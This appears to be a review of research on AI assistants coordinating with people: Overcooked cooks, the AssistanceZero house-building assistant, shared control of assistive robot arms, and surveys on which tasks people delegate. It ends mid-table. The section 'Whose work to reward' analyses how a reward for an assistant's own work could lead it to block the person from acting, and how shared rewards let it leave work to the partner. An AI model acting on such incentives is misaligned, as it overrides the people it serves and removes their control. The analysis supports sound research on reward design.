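Wang and colleagues tested the method with simulated cooks in nine combinations of kitchens and recipes, stopping each run after 100 steps. They also measured how often a cook undid its previous move, for instance by stepping left and then right again. These are the results for two cooks of the same kind:

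| How each cook chooses | Steps needed | Jobs completed | Moves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 98% | 1.0 |
| Same starting belief, but never updated | 37.6 | 95% | 2.6 |
| Updated, but all allocations equally likely at the start | 50.4 | 94% | 5.3 |
| Never shares a job with the other cook | 71.6 | 61% | 13.1 |
| Takes the quickest job and ignores the other cook | 71.1 | 57% | 17.2 |

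Most of the advantage came from a sensible starting belief, which rules out jobs that can't begin yet and favours those that are quick to finish. The cooks needed 15 more steps without this starting belief, and only about 2 more if they had it but didn't update it. Updating mattered more for complicated recipes. The cooks could make a salad by combining the vegetables first or by putting either one on the plate first, and in a kitchen divided by a counter they had to agree on an order. Cooks that didn't update often got stuck, one holding a plate and the other the lettuce, each waiting for the other to put something down.

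Never sharing a job would solve the soup-and-salad problem, but here it did no better than ignoring the other cook. In the divided kitchen, neither cook can finish a recipe alone, so they have to share jobs by passing ingredients over the counter. Avoiding duplicated work therefore requires knowing which jobs need two people and which job the other person has taken.

Bayesian Delegation also worked with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks that ignored each other needed 71.1 steps, and replacing one of them with a Bayesian Delegation cook reduced that to 58.9. Adding a third Bayesian Delegation cook to a pair brought almost no benefit, reducing the steps from 35.3 to 34.5. Wang and colleagues expect larger groups to need more rigid arrangements, such as hierarchies, norms and conventions.

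Forty-five people watched short scenes of two cooks and judged which jobs they were doing, and Bayesian Delegation matched their judgements better than the alternatives did. This is some evidence that the method interprets actions as people do, but it doesn't show that people would find it easy to work with, because the study didn't test it cooking with a person. Its cooks also can't tell when they have finished their part of a shared job. A cook that has passed the lettuce and tomatoes across the counter should move on, but the method treats it as still busy until the other cook has finished chopping.

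### Practising with copies and practising with people

An assistant can also learn to coordinate through practice, but this depends on whom it practises with. Self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself, has produced programs that beat experts at Go and other competitive games. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether it would also produce good partners for people.

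The objective is clear in Carroll and colleagues' version of *Overcooked*. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, which both players receive. In a competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent does even better when the opponent makes a mistake. In one of their illustrations, it gets 7 points instead of the 3 it planned for. In a cooperative game, a program that relies on its partner to help it earn 8 points may get only 1 if the partner does something else.

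In another of their examples, the assistant duplicates work because it assumes the person will play perfectly. A soup is ready, and a second pot needs another onion. The best plan is for the person to add the onion and for the assistant to fetch a dish for the soup. But she is standing next to the dishes and goes to pick one up. The assistant expects her to turn back for the onion, so it fetches a dish as well, and the second pot stays unfilled.

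Carroll and colleagues compared assistants trained by self-play, with a small population of other programs, or with a model of people. To build the model, they recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained a network to imitate them. In the kitchens that one cook can manage, a person working alone can earn roughly 150 to 280 points (8 to 14 soups) in about 1,200 steps.

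Sixty people then each played with one kind of assistant in all five kitchens, for 400 steps in each. The assistant trained with a model of people earned higher average scores than the other two in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it scored statistically significantly higher than the assistants trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population training (p < 0.01). In some cases it scored significantly higher than two people playing together. Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games in which people mostly watched the assistant or got in its way. When they included these, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

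The self-play assistants had the right objective but had learned only one way to earn points. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they waited there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In the ring-shaped kitchen they walked in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The assistant trained with a model of people kept to its route when carrying a dish to the pot, but tended to follow the person's choice when bringing onions.

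People also learned to work around the self-play assistants, which may be why the differences were smaller than in simulation. A team's score can therefore hide how much of the adapting the person had to do, as well as changes in who does what. In experiments reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people paired with an assistant took on more of the deliveries and left more of the onions to it, with no visible change in the team's performance.

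Even an assistant that knows how the game awards points may not know what the person cares about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. An assistant trained to make the most profitable soups still added onions to her tomato soup, and mixed soups were worth nothing.

Since 2019, researchers have found that assistants can learn to work with people without any recordings of people, if they practise under conditions that are varied enough. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn many *Overcooked* kitchens, because habits that suit only one kitchen would no longer work. Later work by Jha and colleagues supported this, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and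 colleagues, 2026). However, most of the more than 700 papers on coordinating with new partners in *Overcooked* varied only the partners.

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They first trained a group of agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late versions of each, so that the group included beginners as well as experts. The agents followed different conventions. For example, when holding an onion below a pot, some preferred to walk left and others to use the pot. They then trained a new assistant with all these partners in many kitchens. The assistant also had to predict the next state of the game, which it could do well only if it anticipated its partner's move.

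Seventy-three people played with this assistant and five others for 200 steps each. It earned the highest average score in both kitchens tested, although it had never trained in either and some of its competitors had. People also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating, and said it got in their way the least. The study did not include an assistant trained with a model of people, so it doesn't show that varied practice is better than learning from people directly.

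*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found in a test with 40 people that practising with a range of imperfect partners made assistants score higher with people and collide with them less. Scores were still generally lower with people than with other programs, partly because some participants had little experience of the game.

Varied practice can help only up to a point. Two people who have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails", will probably both say "heads". An assistant prepared equally for partners who say either word loses the advantage of expecting "heads". Practice partners should therefore vary in the ways that people do, and finding out how people vary still requires evidence about them.

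### When standard training learns to do nothing

In *Overcooked* the assistant already knows what earns points. In Laidlaw and colleagues' house-building game, it has to work out which house the person wants while avoiding work she is about to do. The game is played on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks and lasts up to 1,500 steps. At each step a player can move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Counting every location and block type, there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any given moment. The person sees the planned house as a transparent outline, but the assistant doesn't. It can dig the foundations without knowing much about the house, but it needs to know far more to add the decorations.

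Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. An assistant trained with PPO easily learned to build a house that it could see. When the house was hidden, the assistant contributed 0 per cent of it, and the simulated player took about as many actions with the assistant (203) as alone (200).

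The reward explains much of this failure. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a block that is right with probability *p* earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one-half. Early in training the assistant is nearly always guessing. If it is right 10 per cent of the time, each block loses 0.8 points on average, while doing nothing loses none. It therefore learns to leave the blocks alone before it has learned to predict the house, and so gets little chance to discover that building would earn points once its predictions improved.

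The shared reward makes learning harder because the assistant also gains and loses points through the player's actions, which it controls only indirectly. It has to work out from one noisy total which of its own actions helped. Laidlaw and colleagues tried removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training signal for correct blocks. With all three changes, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions to 191.

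### Predicting the house and the builder separately

The method they developed instead, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from the choice of actions. A neural network with a memory takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action the person might take next;
- the total reward to expect from here on;
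- a first estimate of which actions are worth trying.

Training compares the first two outputs with the actual house and the action the player takes next, so the assistant can learn about houses and builders even from games in which it builds almost nothing. PPO had to learn everything from the reward.

To choose its actions, the assistant plans ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in simulation. AlphaZero, the program on which the method builds, plans this way in chess and Go, where it knows the rules and what counts as winning. In the house-building game, the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a house the assistant can't see, so the search uses the network's predictions for both. Each simulation has four steps:

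1. From the history *h*, select the assistant's action *a* with the highest value of *Q*(*h*, *a*) + *c* · *π*(*a* | *h*) · √*N*(*h*) / (1 + *N*(*h*, *a*)). *Q* is the average result of *a* in earlier simulations, *π* is the network's first estimate of how promising it is, *N*(*h*) counts all the tries from *h* and *N*(*h*, *a*) the tries of *a*. The constant *c* determines how strongly the search favours promising actions that it has seldom tried.
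2. Draw the person's action *p* from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the next state and estimate the reward by averaging over the possible houses: Σ *R*(*s*, *p*, *a*; *θ*) · P(*θ* | *h*′), where *h*′ is the history including the new actions.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not tried before. Use the network's estimate of the reward from there on, and update the averages for all the actions that led to it.

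After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. This also discourages duplicated effort. Suppose the assistant is equally sure that two roof blocks are needed but predicts that the player will place the left one next. In most simulations she would have placed that block anyway, so the pair gains more if the assistant places the one on the right.

With the same simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the network's estimates, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during the game. In a separate test, an assistant without memory made no useful contribution, presumably because it had to remember what the player had done to infer which house the player was building.

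Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight versions of the simulated player. Some imitated recordings the team had made of five people in 18 building sessions, and in half of the sessions an experienced player acted as the assistant. Other versions learned to earn as many points as possible. The most successful approach combined imitation with planning. The table compares one version of each kind with real people building alone. A lower prediction error means the version predicted real people's actions better.

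| Player | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for points, with search | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

The version trained for points built far faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. The imitator predicted them well, but small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Players that combined imitation with planning came close to people on both measures. Assistants trained with them generally worked best with other simulated players, and those trained with point-maximising players did worst. This fits the *Overcooked* result, where assistants that expected a perfect partner did worse with people than assistants trained on recordings of people.

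### Tests against imitation and with real people

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modelled on common ways of training AI products. The first resembled a program that autocompletes code. It had learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated games and acted only when it was confident. The second started from the same network, which Laidlaw and colleagues then trained to imitate the experienced player who had helped in half of the recorded sessions. These are the results with the most realistic simulated player:

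| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the player about 65 actions, roughly a quarter of her work, while the other assistants saved only 4 or 5. An assistant that predicts what she will do next may do it at the same time as she does. A good partner would use the prediction to find something else to do. The comparison with the imitation-trained assistant is less conclusive, because that assistant had only nine sessions with a human assistant to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of training settings to improve it, but more recordings might have helped more. They did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the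 method behind many chatbots. People would have had to judge single actions, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

Sixteen people then took part in a study of their own building. Each built the same house five times: once for practice, then alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order. They did not know which assistant they had. They rated each one's helpfulness out of 5:

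| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone, and several were impressed that it learned from corrections. Although it had trained only with a simulated player, it was useful to real people who wanted a house it had never seen, but clearly less useful than an expert. With 16 participants, the estimates are imprecise, and because everyone built the same house repeatedly, the study can't show how well people and the assistant would divide an unfamiliar job. Counting only finished blocks would also miss how the assistant's mistakes affected the person's work.

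### Whose work to reward

An assistant that shares a reward with a capable partner can also score well by leaving the work to that partner. Carroll and colleagues found this when they trained assistants directly with a competent model of people. In most kitchens, the assistants never learned to play well and let their partner earn the points. The researchers solved this by having the assistants practise with copies of themselves first, then gradually introducing the model of people.

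Rewarding the assistant only for its own work, as Laidlaw and colleagues tried with PPO, seems a more direct solution. It also gives a clearer training signal, because the assistant no longer has to separate its effect from the player's. But they warn in a footnote that this changes the problem and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by preventing the player from acting so that it can do the work itself.

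Suppose the two can correctly place 100 blocks in an hour if they build together, and the assistant can place 90 if it keeps her away from the site (the numbers are invented).

| | She places | Assistant places | Shared reward | Reward for the assistant's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They build together | 60 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| The assistant keeps her away | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The shared reward favours building together, but a reward for the assistant's own work favours keeping the player away, even though she ends up with less of the house. The assistant could do this by standing in the doorway or always taking the block she was about to place. Laidlaw and colleagues did not report this behaviour. When they trained an assistant with PPO and rewarded it only for its own actions, without the extra signal for correct blocks, it built 3.5 per cent of the house and the player's workload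 did not change. The incentive would matter more for an assistant that was good enough to exploit it.

Counting only the person's effort can lead to the same division of work. Freedman and colleagues point out that if both parties can do the whole task, an assistant judged by how much work it saves the person does best by doing everything. If the assistant makes both the soup and the salad, her work falls from 40 minutes to 0, but dinner takes 40 minutes. If they split the jobs, she works for 20 minutes and dinner is ready in 20. Freedman and colleagues suggest penalizing inaction as well as effort. If a minute of waiting counts as much as a minute of cooking, the penalty is 40 minutes when the assistant does everything and 20 when they split the jobs.

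A designer can also measure the assistant's contribution by subtracting what the person would achieve alone from what the two achieve in total. If she could place 70 blocks alone in the hour, building together adds 30 and keeping her away adds only 20. The ranking is the same as under the shared reward, because the same 70 is subtracted from both totals. This measure requires a good estimate of what the person would have done without help.

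Even with the shared reward, the assistant has a reason to include her only while her work adds to the total. If the assistant became fast enough to place 110 blocks alone, but the two of them together still placed only 100, the shared reward would also be higher if it kept her away.

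## How much control to leave the person during a joint action

When a person makes soup while her assistant makes salad, each controls their own movements. But when she steers a robot arm with a joystick and the assistant steers the same arm, the system has to turn their two commands into one movement. Engineers call this shared autonomy, and much of the research on it concerns people who cannot use their own arms.

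People who use assistive robotic arms have good reason to want help, because an arm can move and turn in six or more ways but a joystick usually controls only two or three of them at a time. The person has to keep switching between modes. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* cites an expert user who said that picking up a piece of fruit and bringing it to the mouth could take up to 45 minutes. Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken (2023), in *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms*, describe interviews with three people who used such an arm every day but had given up using it for basic tasks such as eating, and relied on caregivers instead.

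### Blending two commands

The most common way to combine the commands is to take a weighted average:

output = *α* · *a* + (1 − *α*) · *p*,

where *a* is the assistant's command, *p* is the person's, and *α* is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 she steers alone, and at 1 the assistant does.

Suppose the person wants a cup ahead of the arm and to the right. Her joystick command would move the arm straight forward at 10 cm a second. The assistant would move it at the same speed directly towards the cup, covering 8 cm to the right and 6 cm forward each second.

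| *α* | Movement to the right | Movement forward | Angle from her command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 cm/s | 9 cm/s | 13° |
| 0.75 | 6 cm/s | 7 cm/s | 41° |

When *α* is 0.25, the arm mostly goes where she pushes, and at 0.75 it mostly goes to the cup. Suppose she changes her mind and pushes at full speed directly away from the cup. At 0.25 the arm backs away at 5 cm a second, but at 0.75 it keeps moving towards the cup at the same speed. If both commands have the same top speed, she can't reverse the arm once *α* is above one-half. A designer who wants her to be able to stop it has to give her a separate way to do so.

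Averaging the person's input with the assistant's can also produce a movement that neither would have chosen. If the person steers left around a vase and the assistant steers right, an equal blend goes straight into it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) lists this as one of two main drawbacks of blending. The other is that a blending system has to predict a single goal before it can help.

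Designers usually tie *α* to the assistant's confidence in that prediction. One simple measure uses the distance *d* from the arm to the nearest object it could grasp:

confidence = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *D* is the distance beyond which the assistant gives no help. If *D* is 40 cm and *α* equals the confidence, the assistant contributes nothing at 50 cm, a quarter of the command at 30 cm and three-quarters at 10 cm. So the person gets the most help when she has nearly arrived.

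Newer systems use more information to divide control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a robot that acts on its own until an operator corrects it. The operator gets more control if the robot is uncertain, if the robot's and operator's commands point in different directions, or if the operator pushes hard. With a rule like this, the person in the example could take the arm back by pushing firmly away from the cup.

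### Helping before the goal is clear

An assistant can often help before it knows what the person is reaching for. Suppose a cup is ahead to the left and a can is ahead to the right, and the assistant estimates that she is equally likely to want either. The table gives invented figures for how many more seconds she would need after each possible movement.

| Next movement | If she wants the cup | If she wants the can | Average |
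|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Towards the cup | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Towards the can | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Moving forward is best because it brings the arm closer to both objects. The assistant should turn towards the cup only once it is more than two-thirds sure that she wants it. A blending system would wait for a confident prediction and leave her to do this first part alone.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) turned this idea into a method. The assistant estimates how likely each of her possible goals is, calculates how well each movement would serve each goal, and favours movements that do well on average. Finding the best plan would take too much computation, so the method assumes that the assistant will know the goal for certain after its next movement. As a result, the assistant never moves the arm just to find out what she wants.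 Javdani and colleagues considered this an advantage, since people would probably find such probing frustrating.

The assistant updates its belief about what she wants only from her joystick commands. If it also used the path of the arm, it would count its own movements towards the cup as evidence that she wanted the cup.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried this planning method and a blending system. With each, they used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the planning method and moved the joysticks less. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for planning. With so few people, this preference was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found that people were willing to give up control for speed.

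Participants felt significantly more in control with blending. One recognised that planning was faster but disliked feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. In the recordings, people who preferred blending often pushed against the planned movements, while some who preferred planning let the arm do most of the moving and only corrected its course. The assistant may have identified which object people wanted but not how they wanted to reach it.

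The preference did not carry over to a harder task, where people were willing to give up some control for help with the part they found difficult. In the 2017 experiment, 23 able-bodied people used a robot arm to spear pieces of food with a fork, controlling two directions of movement at a time. They tried direct control, blending, planning and full automation. Their sense of control fell with each step towards more automation, but they ranked planning significantly higher than blending, probably because the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. The blending system gave no help for 69 per cent of the time because its confidence in its prediction of the goal was too low, and it took 29 seconds on average to reach the level needed to start helping.

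Full automation was fastest, yet participants tended to prefer steering themselves, though that difference was not significant. The automatic system also chose which piece of food to pick up, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Because that complaint was about getting the wrong food, it is weak evidence of how people would feel about a machine that knew what they wanted.

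### When the assistant already knows the goal

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, removed this source of doubt by telling the assistant which object to reach. Twenty-four people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the assistant computed a straight line to the object. The system blended the two commands to set the arm's direction, but the person alone set its speed. The arm stopped if she let go of the joystick, even when the assistant had full control of the direction.

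In the first part, participants grasped a small can of tomato paste ten times, in five pairs, without knowing how much help they were getting. They said which grasp in each pair had involved more help. Most noticed a difference in *α* of 0.2, but not one of 0.1. After the second grasp of each pair, they also rated their sense of agency, the experience of causing and controlling what happens. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the arm had obeyed them, whether they had controlled it, whether it had moved as they intended and whether they had caused its movement. The five rated grasps used *α* values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

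All four ratings fell as the help increased. The steps from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.75 each made a significant difference on every question. A little help had no clear effect on people's sense of agency, and neither did increasing the assistant's control of the direction from three-quarters to all of it.

More help also made the arm's path shorter, so the grasps with the longest paths tended to have the highest agency ratings (r = 0.52). This correlation arises partly because the assistant always commanded a straight line, so the path was bound to get shorter as the assistant's share of control grew. The correlation also combines all five levels of help, so it doesn't show that a person who feels more in control at a given level steers less efficiently.

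Collier and colleagues conclude that assistance can come close to the best performance and still preserve people's sense of agency. They base this on some grasps with a lot of help, in which the path was nearly the shortest possible and the agency rating was above 3, the neutral point. These grasps show that both are possible together, but the people may still have felt less agency than they would have when steering alone. The evidence also doesn't identify a setting that would achieve both for most people.

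The researchers suggest measuring the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. According to one theory in cognitive science, people compare what they expected an action to do with what happened, and feel less in control when the two differ. Agency ratings were lower when the average angle was larger, which fits this theory. In the example with the cup, the angle is 13 degrees at an *α* of 0.25 and 41 degrees at 0.75. If she had pushed directly towards the cup, it would have been zero at both settings. An assistant might therefore preserve her sense of agency without reducing its help, by learning the route she prefers. Collier and colleagues have not yet tested an assistant that adjusts its help to keep this angle small.

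*SoftNash* (2025) tests in finer steps how the sense of agency changes with the strength of help. It studies software that guides a person's movements and can be made softer, so that it resists less. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agency ratings were 2.05 with conventional guidance and 6.37 with none. At a moderate softness the average was 5.39, about three-quarters of the way up. Softer settings than this added little to agency and made movements less accurate. People reported the lowest workload at low to moderate softness, and the highest with very soft guidance or none. This is better evidence than Collier and colleagues' data on individual grasps that a middle setting can keep most of both the benefit of help and the sense of agency.

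### The level people choose

In the second part of their experiment, Collier and colleagues let participants set *α* with a dial. Each person grasped a thin water bottle four times and a golf ball on a tee four times, and could turn the dial before or during each attempt. The researchers told them that speed didn't matter. These are the average settings over the 192 attempts:

| Average *α* | Share of attempts |
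|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 53.6% |
| About 1 | 20.3% |
| 0 | 4.7% |
| Other values | 21.4% |

The dial always started at 0.5, so the first row may show only that many people left it alone. In two-thirds of attempts, people didn't change the setting during the grasp, and the researchers suspect that using the dial while steering was too demanding. A later experiment could start the dial at a different position each time to see how much the starting point matters.

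Choices of either extreme are more informative, because people had to turn the dial to get there. They chose full help in about 39 attempts and no help in 9, even though full help had given people a low sense of agency in the first part. A person can notice that she has less control and still decide that the help is worth it, so a designer can't infer her preferred setting from her agency ratings.

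In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016), 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, customised how the arm shared control with them. All of them settled on a setting, but according to Collier and colleagues, the settings they chose did not give the best performance, even though they had tried the one that did.

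### Three weeks with a robot arm

Collier and colleagues also cite a study of people with spinal cord injuries as evidence that people may prefer more control to less effort. Kim, Hazlett and colleagues reported its first results in a 2010 conference paper, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. Ten people, injured 17 years earlier on average, practised with a robot arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks. They used it to fetch six household objects, such as a juice bottle and a remote control, from two shelves.

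The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group directed every movement and turn of a robotic arm's gripper. The other clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm fetched it automatically. Afterwards, both groups completed a questionnaire about how the arm affected their lives, with scores from −3 to 3.

| | Manual control | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.18 | 1.97 |
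| Adaptability | 2.70 | 2.13 |
| Self-esteem | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.19 | 2.00 |

Automatic control took less effort, but the manual group was slightly more satisfied overall, by 0.19 points. If each group had five members, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Kronhardt and colleagues report no significant difference in satisfaction. The automatic group scored higher on self-esteem. Each participant used only one kind of control, so none chose between them. The study gives good evidence that saving people effort didn't make them more satisfied, but only weak evidence that they preferred manual control.

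The journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), reports that both groups took about the same time to complete tasks by the end of the three weeks. With practice, the manual group had become faster and needed fewer commands, while the automatic group's results had become more consistent. The automatic system still required significantly less effort. An experiment that lasted only one session would have overestimated how much time automation saves.

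### Disliking errors and disliking automation

A person may reject automation because she wants to steer, or because the machine steers badly. The spinal-cord-injury study suggests that the second reason matters. Needing more clicks correlated strongly with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (r = −0.90), but only weakly in the manual group (r = −0.30). Where the automatic system worked best, the two groups were about equally satisfied. These correlations come from a handful of people, but they suggest that people tolerate their own clumsiness better than a machine's.

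The feeding experiment supports the same conclusion. Eight people failed to pick up a piece of food in a fully automatic attempt, and five of them blamed the algorithm. Nineteen failed while steering themselves, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick, their viewpoint or a system that seemed "off". With blending and planning, people did not blame the algorithm for its mistakes. A person with some control can correct small errors, and planning had a slightly higher success rate than full automation, though the difference was not significant. But the planning method couldn't recognise such corrections, so if it had misjudged the food's position, it kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place.

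*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) also concludes from earlier research that people tend to reject highly automated robots that make more errors. But errors can't explain everything, because people in Collier and colleagues' experiment felt less in control when the assistant did more of the steering, even though it knew the goal and took the shortest path to it. Better prediction would probably make automation more popular without fully restoring people's sense of agency.

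More automation doesn't always lower people's sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite experiments outside robotics in which people felt more in control with assistance, partly because they took credit for the better results, even when they knew about the help. In a survey of 21 people about household robots, *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) found that having a third party program or operate the robot reduced people's sense of agency more than letting it act autonomously.

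### Who took part, and for how long

Most of these results come from people who don't need the arm. Collier and colleagues recruited from the general population, and more than half of their participants were between 18 and 24. They warn that people with disabilities may experience agency differently, so the results may not apply to them. Someone who depends on caregivers for every meal might value steering more than a student does because it is one of the few things she can do alone, or value it less because it tires her and she has to do it every day.

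Experience may matter as much as disability. *AssistDLO* (2026), a study of people handling flexible objects such as cables by remote control, found that novices preferred physical help with the movement. Experts preferred visual help, which showed them more but let them do the steering. They also reported a significantly greater loss of authority with one form of physical help than with no help. If this is typical, a person might want less help as she becomes more skilled. But people can also grow to like an assistant once they can predict what it will do. One participant in the 2015 experiment disliked the planning method at first and began to prefer it slightly with practice.

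The studies from 2026 test new devices and forms of help, so they don't replicate Collier and colleagues' experiment, and their samples are no larger. *SAPS* (2026) tested 14 able-bodied users. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) compared manual control with three kinds of assistance in a study of 12 people. All 12 used manual control first, so practice could have made the assisted methods look better than they are. *SUBTA* (2026) added visual guidance to a system that already helped people assemble objects with two robot arms. The 12 participants' sense of control rose from about 5.4 to 5.8. The increase was not significant, but there was no sign that the extra guidance made them feel overruled. Like the experts' preference in the cable study, this suggests that an assistant can sometimes help by showing the person something and leaving the movement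 to her.

### Putting a value on control

Javdani and colleagues suggest changing the assistant's cost function so that the assistant avoids behaviour people dislike, and learning that function separately for each person. For example, suppose that a movement takes 30 seconds without help, 20 with half help and 16 with full help, and that the person rates her agency at 4.5, 3.5 and 2 respectively (the numbers are invented). If each point of agency is worth *w* seconds to her, the best level of help is the one that maximises *w* · agency − seconds.

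| Level of help | *w* = 0 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −30 | −7.5 | 24 |
| Half | −20 | −2.5 | 22 |
| Full | −16 | −6 | 8 |

Full help is best for someone who cares only about speed. Half help is best when *w* is between about 2.7 and 10, and above 10 she should steer alone. Half help suits a wide range of people in this example because the first half of the help saves 10 seconds and loses one point of agency, while the second half saves only 4 seconds and loses 1.5 points. With a harder movement, such as turning a fork with a two-way joystick, full help could save minutes, so even someone who values control highly might want it.

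The assistant can't work out *w* from knowing that she wants the cup. It could ask her, watch how she sets a dial, or notice how often she pushes against its movements, though she may also push back because it has misjudged the goal. Her value of *w* can change, for example when she is tired or in a hurry, so she needs an easy way to change the level of help. Because any estimate of *w* can be wrong, releasing the joystick should stop the arm at every level, as it did in Collier and colleagues' experiment.

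## Which tasks people want to keep for themselves

Suppose a person values a good dinner at 100 points. The time she would spend cooking it is worth 40 points to her, but her enjoyment of cooking is worth 55. Her assistant can cook the same dinner. It knows what she wants to eat and what her time is worth, but not that she enjoys cooking.

| | Dinner | Her time | Total the assistant counts | Her enjoyment | Full total |
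|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She cooks | 100 | −40 | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| The assistant cooks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The assistant compares 60 with 100 and takes over, which leaves her 15 points worse off. It was right about the dinner and her time, and it chose the better option under its reward function, but that function omitted her enjoyment. It won't detect the mistake from the outcome, because the same function scores the result as a 40-point gain for her.

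Although she enjoys cooking, she would do better to let the assistant do it if it could make a dinner worth 130. If she enjoyed cooking by less than 40 points, the assistant would have made the right decision despite ignoring her enjoyment. Ignoring enjoyment leads to a wrong decision only when people like a task more than they mind the time it takes, and the assistant can't do it much better. Researchers have mostly studied which tasks people would rather keep by asking them what they would hand over.

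### What people would hand over in daily life

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks for an AI agent, five in each of nine areas of life. Each respondent saw one randomly chosen task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). This produced 2,601 ratings.

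| Area | One of its five tasks | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Practising a language | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
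| Creative work | Writing stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Keeping a journal | 1.51 |

In most cases, respondents wanted to hand over part of the task. They wanted to hand over all of it in 15 per cent of cases and none of it in 16 per cent. For mental health, 31.8 per cent wanted the AI to do nothing, compared with about 10 per cent each for travel and learning. The share who wanted to hand over everything was largest for communication, at 25.3 per cent.

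An average near the middle can result from opposite preferences. In personal finance, 18.7 per cent of respondents wanted to hand over nothing and 17.0 per cent wanted to hand over everything, so an assistant that did half of everyone's budgeting would disappoint both groups. The list of tasks also limits how much a designer can learn from the averages. The household tasks included finding recipes and planning repairs, but not cooking or doing repairs by hand. Many people who would let an agent find a recipe might still want to cook the dish themselves.

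### Trust, fulfilment and the final say

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how the amount of automation respondents wanted varied with their other answers. The estimates compare people of similar background judging tasks in the same area, and hold the remaining answers constant. Each row of the table gives the change in desired automation, on a scale from 0 to 4, for a one-point difference on a five-point question.

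| One point more of | Change in wanted automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
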